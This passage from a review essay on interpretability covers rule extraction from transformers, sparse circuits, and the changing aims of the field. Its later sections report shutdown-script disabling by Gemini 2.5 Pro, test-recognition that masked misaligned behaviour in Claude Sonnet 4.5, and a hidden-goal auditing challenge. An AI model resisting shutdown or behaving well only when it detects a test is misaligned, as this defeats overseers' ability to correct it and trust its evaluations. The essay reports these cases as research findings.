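Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, used the code to investigate errors that weren't apparent from the usual scores. Their program for frequency ranking got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers. Another program, which reports how often each symbol occurs in a sequence, was right on every test sequence but answered "six" when given seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted seven correctly. It couldn't output the answer because its list of possible answers stopped at six,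 since no training example had required a seven. Lee and colleagues then tested a second network of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols and found 42 errors, all on inputs where a symbol appeared six or seven times. After they added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks made no errors.

Lee and colleagues used such code to partly explain a mistake in frequency ranking. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answers 4, 4, 1. One head correctly counts four 4s. In the second place of the answer, this count lowers the score for 3 from 15.9 to 7.3 but the score for 4 only from 15.8 to 14.4, so 4 wins where 3 otherwise would have. The analysis identifies the step that changed the second number from 3 to 4, although it did not recover the whole ranking algorithm.

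The code also describes only the network that remains after the choices become all-or-nothing. Partway through training on addition, a network that still used mixtures got 90.5% of complete answers right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2%, so the program would have been a very poor description of that network.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the number of connections instead of the operations. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a string with a single or double quotation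 mark.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

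Gao and colleagues used the circuit for closing nested lists to predict how the model would handle new inputs. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. Because the average shrinks as the text grows, the researchers expected the model to lose track of the nesting in long lists. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

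Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. So they also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect.

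In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the small, readable circuits but found that they often misdescribed the model. In one experiment, the circuit had a nonsensical task: to output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The corresponding circuit for "he" and "she" needed about ten nodes. Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the circuit.

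Another experiment used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Many of the circuits did this, and they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time on those sentences, so it can't have relied on that shortcut.

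Drori used different tasks from Gao and colleagues and set removed activations to zero, whereas they used averages. Drori thinks averages may be more faithful. The results count against this way of searching for circuits, not against sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports sparse training, reporting that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

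### From small networks to code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted Python programs from recurrent networks that had no special restrictions. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. Train networks of increasing size and keep the smallest that performs the task perfectly in tests.
2. Rewrite the hidden state in simpler coordinates, so that many weights become 0 or 1. Apart from some rounding, this leaves the network's answers unchanged, unlike the averaging of weights in MofN.
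3. Look for discrete values in the hidden states. If a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. States that form four clusters can stand for two bits.
4. List how each input changes these values, find the shortest formula that fits the list, and put the formulas into a program.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current digit and the carry. The program extracted from the network updates the digit and carry the way a person does when adding in columns. Michaud and colleagues used a proof tool to show that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. The proof covers the program but not the network, whose hidden states might still drift out of their clusters on very long inputs. If the states stay in their clusters,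 the program should also predict the effect of an intervention such as changing only the carry, which moves the network to another of the four clusters.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the other 30 were failures of extraction. For some tasks, the hidden states almost formed a grid, but noise put a few values in the wrong place, so no formula fitted the resulting list. For others, such as tracking which digit had been most common so far, the network used continuous quantities, so there were no discrete states to find.

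Even a successful program depends on the choice of coordinates. For a network that sums the last five numbers, MIPS without step 2 produced a program with starting values such as 198 and 483, in which most updates mixed several variables. With step 2, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs are correct and describe the same hidden states. When the states stand for bits, MIPS tries every way to assign bit patterns to clusters and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest program, so the variable names depend on program length as well as on the network.

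Extracting code from an ordinary transformer is harder because information can take many paths through it. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate the whole network into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Each path becomes a separate variable. For example, an attention head in the first layer becomes four tables showing how tokens and positions attend to other tokens and positions. The translation is exact if a linear function can replace the step that rescales activations in each layer, but the resulting program grows exponentially with the number of layers.

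Huang and colleagues then remove whatever has little effect on the output and try to replace each remaining table with a simple instruction, such as "find the same token". They call the result "causally faithful" if its predictions match the original model's at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. This threshold measures fidelity to the model's predictions, so meeting it is weaker evidence about intermediate steps than readers might expect from the name. The translation provides the link to those steps, because each variable corresponds to a path through the network.

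When a small transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in training, the method often recovered a short program from it. One program finds the most common symbol by comparing counts, and another tracks brackets by counting them. Extraction failed on transformers that couldn't handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models rely on more entangled mechanisms. But the assumption about rescaling also tended to hold only for models that generalised to longer inputs, which could explain part of the failure.

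### Many narrow rules in a language model

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and what they learn doesn't look much like a short program. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied problems such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B and three other models. They found that single neurons in the MLP layers act as narrow rules. One neuron fires for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Together these neurons favour the correct answer, 158, though none determines it alone.

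For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues listed pattern types and assigned a neuron to a type if more than 60% of the relevant sums matched. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one pattern.

To test the patterns, they first ablated all the neurons of one type. On sums that fit the pattern, this lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy fell less on other sums. They then used the numbers in each sum to predict which neurons it would need. Ablating those neurons lowered accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons whose patterns didn't apply.

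The rules were less useful for explaining errors. Sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. A list of patterns therefore can't predict the model's mistakes unless it also includes how strongly each neuron responds.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) found that fairly simple rules approximate some features in attention layers reasonably well, while others have no concise description.

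### Rules for when a neuron matters

Nikankin and colleagues had to think of the pattern types themselves. MechaRule, which Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) introduced in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, automates most of the process by combining older rule extraction with circuit discovery:

1. Propose rules from behaviour. A language model compares problems that the studied model got right and wrong, and suggests features such as "the first number is divisible by 3". A rule learner combines these into rules that predict success. This step is pedagogical extraction.
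2. Reduce the search. The rules divide the problems into groups, and EAP-IG produces a shortlist of internal activations that may affect them.
3. Ablate in groups. If replacing a whole group of activations with their averages clearly changes fewer than 20% of answers, MechaRule discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in two and repeats the test until it reaches single activations. With one influential activation among 1,000, this takes about 20 ablations.
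4. Write a rule for each influential activation that predicts which answers will change when a researcher ablates it. Problems that played no part in the earlier steps provide the test.

These activations, which Sovrano and colleagues call neurons, are single coordinates of an MLP layer's output, not the hidden units that Nikankin and colleagues studied. A rule counts as good if the correlation between predicted and actual changes is at least 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Over two tasks and three models, MechaRule found 1,749 influential neurons, 399 of which had good rules on the held-out problems. For arithmetic, 241 of 485 neurons had good rules.

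| Model | Accuracy on arithmetic | Influential neurons | Good rule on held-out problems | Good rule when chosen and scored on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 |

In Qwen2-7B, far more neurons passed on the held-out problems than on the full set, which is odd because a rule normally fits the data used to choose it at least as well as it predicts new cases. The two counts come from slightly different procedures, but the gap is a reason to treat the count of 114 with some caution.

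Sovrano and colleagues compared the group search with ablating every shortlisted activation separately, using one of the starting rules for each model. The search worked well on problems that the models had answered correctly, as intended. With only 2% to 4% as many ablations, it found 456 of the 596 influential neurons, including all 89 that changed at least half the answers. On problems that the models had got wrong, it found only 24 of 207 influential neurons. The search can miss a neuron because the neuron's effect can disappear when a whole group is ablated at once, and the search then discards the group.

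The starting rules made a modest difference. Across both tasks, MechaRule found 399 good rules with them, 342 when it grouped problems by the model's internal representations instead, and 124 when the starting rules came from scrambled results.

Unlike a surrogate's rules, these rules predict the effect of an intervention. A rule might predict that ablating a neuron changes the answer whenever the result is between 175 and 200, but it doesn't give the new answer, the effect of ablating two neurons together or what the neuron computes. Sovrano and colleagues say their evidence shows that a neuron is necessary under ablation, not that it is sufficient or that the rule is the only possible one. The strongest neurons in Qwen2 were mostly in early layers, while Nikankin and colleagues had concentrated on the middle and late layers that write the answer, so the two sets of rules describe different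 parts of the computation.

### Conditions for a causally faithful rule

These cases are too few to establish firm conditions, but in the successful ones the network's relevant states were few enough, or simple enough, for a rule to cover them. MIPS worked when hidden states formed clusters or grids and failed when they were continuous. Continuous values don't always prevent success. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted how a bracket counter with continuous values would fail, but they had to describe the averaging as well as when each neuron was on.

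Training usually helped produce such states. Training imposed them on Transformer Programs and sparse transformers, and Huang and colleagues succeeded only with models that had learned to handle longer inputs. Nearly half the extractions in the MIPS benchmark failed, even though every network had perfect accuracy.

A causally faithful rule must also specify which components carry out its steps. Drori's readable circuits show that this isn't enough, so the rule should also be tested on interventions that weren't used to find it. MechaRule does this on new arithmetic problems, but always with the same kind of ablation. A harder test would also change the kind of intervention, for example by giving a neuron the value it has on another problem or by ablating two neurons whose rules both apply.

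Researchers with access to a large model's weights can name components and run held-out tests, as they did on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But large models mostly lack small, discrete states and training that favours them. A single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations, and how strongly it activates matters as well as whether it activates. Sparse training discourages this, unlike ordinary training, but requires too much computation to be practical for the largest models.

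## What a rule can predict without matching the mechanism

When no causally faithful rule is available, a weaker description might still be useful if it predicts what a model will do. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on small transformers whose training data fitted two different rules.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

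Each network reads a string of up to 40 brackets and outputs yes or no. Under the counting rule, the output is yes if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | training |
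| (())) | no | no | training |
|)( | yes | no | later test only |

The two rules agree on every training string, so a network could learn either one and make no mistakes. Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers of one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the random seed and the weight decay (a penalty that pushes weights towards zero). All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but they differed greatly on the new ones. On those, 66 always answered yes, as the counting rule does, while 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, answered yes whenever the first bracket was an opening one. That shortcut gives many wrong answers on ordinary strings, so these networks must have used it only on unfamiliar ones.

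Li and colleagues then used only ordinary strings to look for attention heads that seemed to track nesting. A position breaks the nesting rule if more brackets have closed than opened by that point, which happens only at the third bracket in "())(". They counted a head as hierarchical if its attention from the end of the string separated the rule-breaking positions from the rest on at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Most of the networks with hierarchical heads had "sign-matching" heads, which attend to the rule-breaking positions if the string ends on one and to the other positions if it doesn't. Fewer had "violation-detecting" heads, which attend to the rule-breaking positions in either case.

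Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the new strings. Of all the networks that did so, 68% had a hierarchical head. Li and colleagues also made predictions for networks they had set aside. The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a random nesting network above a random non-nesting one, so 0.5 is chance.

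| Information used for the prediction | Score, familiar training settings | Score, new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| The training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For networks trained in familiar ways, the training settings predicted the rule better than the heads did, so there was no need to look inside the networks. The heads were useful when the settings were new.

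### Heads that predict a rule and suppress it

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads produce the nesting behaviour by forcing every head in a network to spread its attention equally over all earlier positions. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so those heads had been reducing adherence to the rule that they predict. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

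This result depends on which strings the researchers used to classify the heads. The suppression appears for heads that are sign-matching on the new strings, but a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings attended to the rule-breaking positions on the new ones. When Li and colleagues classified heads on ordinary strings, as they had for their forecasts, ablation tended to make networks with either type of head follow the nesting rule less. The heads behind the forecasts and the heads that suppress the rule are therefore overlapping groups, which makes the separation between prediction and cause less clear. Some separation remains because heads classified on the new strings were also associated with the nesting rule.

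The ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and new strings were weakly correlated, at 0.24. This matters for circuits too, because researchers usually ablate components on the same sort of prompt they used to find the circuit. A component that seems unimportant on those prompts may still matter on others.

The other experiment trained 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, to turn English statements into questions. The training sentences fitted two rules, which were to move the first auxiliary verb to the front or to move the main clause's auxiliary there. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives a question starting with "Doesn't", while the second gives one starting with "Does". Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that put more than 20% of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary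 in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85% of all the models that favoured that rule had such a head.

Those figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models favoured the main-clause rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right 67% of the time. Among the 20 models without the head, the share was about 40%. The head is informative, but less so than the 76% suggests. Ablating it changed behaviour on new sentences by less than a percentage point on average, so the head helped predict the models' behaviour but had little average effect on it.

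Both experiments need many networks that differ in the behaviour of interest, so somebody with a single large model can't calculate such a correlation. Li and colleagues also accept that their conditions may not hold for real-world models. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others in which features that cause a model's answers predicted its errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features that don't. Looking for causes may therefore still be the better way to find predictive patterns, even though such patterns need not be causes.

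### Realists, instrumentalists and idealised models

Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist. Instrumentalists think science should predict what people will observe, and needn't uncover fundamental truths about the world. Some take the same view of minds, and say that talking about beliefs and desires helps predict what people do even if beliefs and desires aren't real. On this view, a hierarchical head belongs in an account of the network if it helps predict how the network will treat new strings.

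Realists hold that the concepts in a good theory refer to real things that act on the world. For them, an explanation of a network has to name the causes of its behaviour, and a sign-matching head that suppresses nesting can't be what makes the network follow the nesting rule. Hubert and Malfatti (2022), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, defend a demanding view like this. They argue that ideal understanding requires an account to be true and to represent the phenomenon accurately, among other conditions, but not to make novel predictions. A true account of a network could meet their conditions even if it were too complicated to predict anything with.

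The disagreement is smaller in practice because people can also observe the effects of interventions. An instrumentalist who wants to predict the result of an ablation or an interchange intervention needs a description that gets the relevant causes right. The bracket heads are good for predicting answers to new strings, but they would mislead anyone who used them to predict the effect of an ablation.

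Philosophers who defend surrogates as simplified scientific models point to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. The law assumes that molecules don't attract one another and take up no space. These assumptions are false, but students who learn the law still understand something about gases. A linear surrogate for a credit model is also false about how the model calculates its answers. It may still help an applicant, because a weight of zero on a feature shows that small changes to it would hardly affect the decision. If idealised models can give understanding, then neither imperfect fidelity nor a different method of calculation disqualifies a surrogate. Critics reply that the false parts only make a model convenient, and that all the understanding comes from the true parts.

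Users of a surrogate seldom know its limits as precisely as physicists know those of the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at room temperature, the law agrees to within half a percent with the more accurate van der Waals equation when the gas fills 25 litres, but gives a pressure about 11% too high when the gas fills one litre.

*SIDEs* (2024) contrasts the gas law with an idealisation that failed. In 2021 a Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution and, to save computation, assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. The simplification put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed it. Both the gas law and the nitrogen model contain falsehoods, but those in the nitrogen model distorted what people wanted to know. The rule sets in the bail study had the same fault when they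 left out race and gender, because those features mattered most to the students judging the model. *SIDEs* concludes that leading methods for ranking features, and for showing what change would have altered a decision, are prone to such failures, and suggests remedies.

### The dispute over interpretability's aims

In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that looking for mechanisms is the wrong approach to large models. They were responding partly to an April essay by Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph were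 enough, they argue, the model could probably have been much smaller, which is close to Rudin's point that a complete explanation could replace the model. A short explanation will also omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. A 2020 study examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network, and found that they barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons. They call this approach representation engineering and have used it to change models' behaviour.

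A model's size is a strong argument against trying to explain it completely, but a weaker one against trying to explain a single behaviour, since that explanation can be short even if the model is huge. Researchers who start from large-scale patterns still face the question of causes. Anyone who edits a pattern of activity to make a model more honest assumes that the pattern affects honesty and doesn't merely accompany it.

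Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a partly similar conclusion. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on safety problems. According to the interviewer Wiblin, Nanda, one of the field's founders, now thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

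Nanda, Engels and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a very large set. Researchers judged these networks by how closely the features reconstructed the original activations. The team say they learned little from this score, because nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would let anyone do. Researchers extracting rules had much the same difficulty with fidelity. The team now measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for their real aim. One such task is to discover a goal that somebody has hidden in a model.

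The team also tries simple methods first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied. This tested their explanation of the behaviour without examining any internal state.

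One commenter on the announcement objected that choosing research for its foreseeable benefits steers people away from deep discoveries, whose benefits nobody can foresee. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also rejects the new approach and its reliance on proxy tasks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a method can succeed on a proxy task and fail at the real goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly plan to lie would do well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. They also agree that part of the field should continue with basic science. In 2025, more people still worked on the older aim. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability, while its page on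 *Reverse engineering* gives 100 to 200 for that field.

Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that monitoring a model through its outputs and written reasoning may become less reliable, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Another is that investigating a model's misconduct, such as attacks on real computer systems, often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

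Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activations into ordinary language. These translations are easy to read, but they need the same tests as any other description, because they might be accurate or might only match what a reader expects. The teams at both companies now try to explain a narrower range of things, but finding the root cause of a particular action still requires a causally faithful account of it.

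### What different uses require

An auditor who wants to know how a fixed system treats a known group of people needs only a rule with high fidelity on those people. The 90.8% reached by the census rule list in the fairwashing study was too low, since that list hid more than half of the gap between men and women in favourable predictions. The largest possible error is easy to calculate. If the rule disagrees with the system on a share d₁ of the men and d₂ of the women, then

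error in the gap ≤ d₁ + d₂

If a rule matches the system's answers for 99% of the people in each of two groups, its estimate of the gap between their refusal rates can be wrong by at most two percentage points, whatever happens inside the system. An auditor who can run the system on everybody could count the refusals directly, but the rule may also show which combinations of features go with a refusal.

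Good results on familiar data don't show that a description will forecast well under new conditions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues expected a classifier built from a few readable autoencoder features to hold up better than others on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The bracket heads passed a more relevant test, in which Li and colleagues checked the heads' forecasts on new strings and on networks with new training settings. The score still fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the settings changed, so a forecast should be reported with how far the test conditions differed from the familiar ones.

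Editing a behaviour requires a causally faithful account of at least the part being changed. A developer who wanted a bracket network to follow the nesting rule might keep its sign-matching heads because they predict nesting, even though ablating them would bring the network closer to the rule. An edit to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more successful. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe how the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction exposed the problem only because the direction affected the model's behaviour. It didn't require an account of the whole model, and it only partly removed the model's awareness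 of being tested.

Ruling out a hidden behaviour is harder, because the explanation must cover everything that could produce it. The 18 bracket networks that judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket were almost always right on ordinary strings, so a rule fitted to their ordinary answers would not have revealed this shortcut. Language models can contain more hidden behaviour than this. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to discover it. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* reports that the team that could only send prompts and read the answers failed. A later comparison of eight techniques found that analysing data and examining the features of a sparse autoencoder worked best. These researchers were looking for something they knew somebody had planted. If the same techniques found nothing in an ordinary model, that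 would be weak evidence that nothing was there, unless they had covered all of the model's computation, which nobody has yet done for a large language model.
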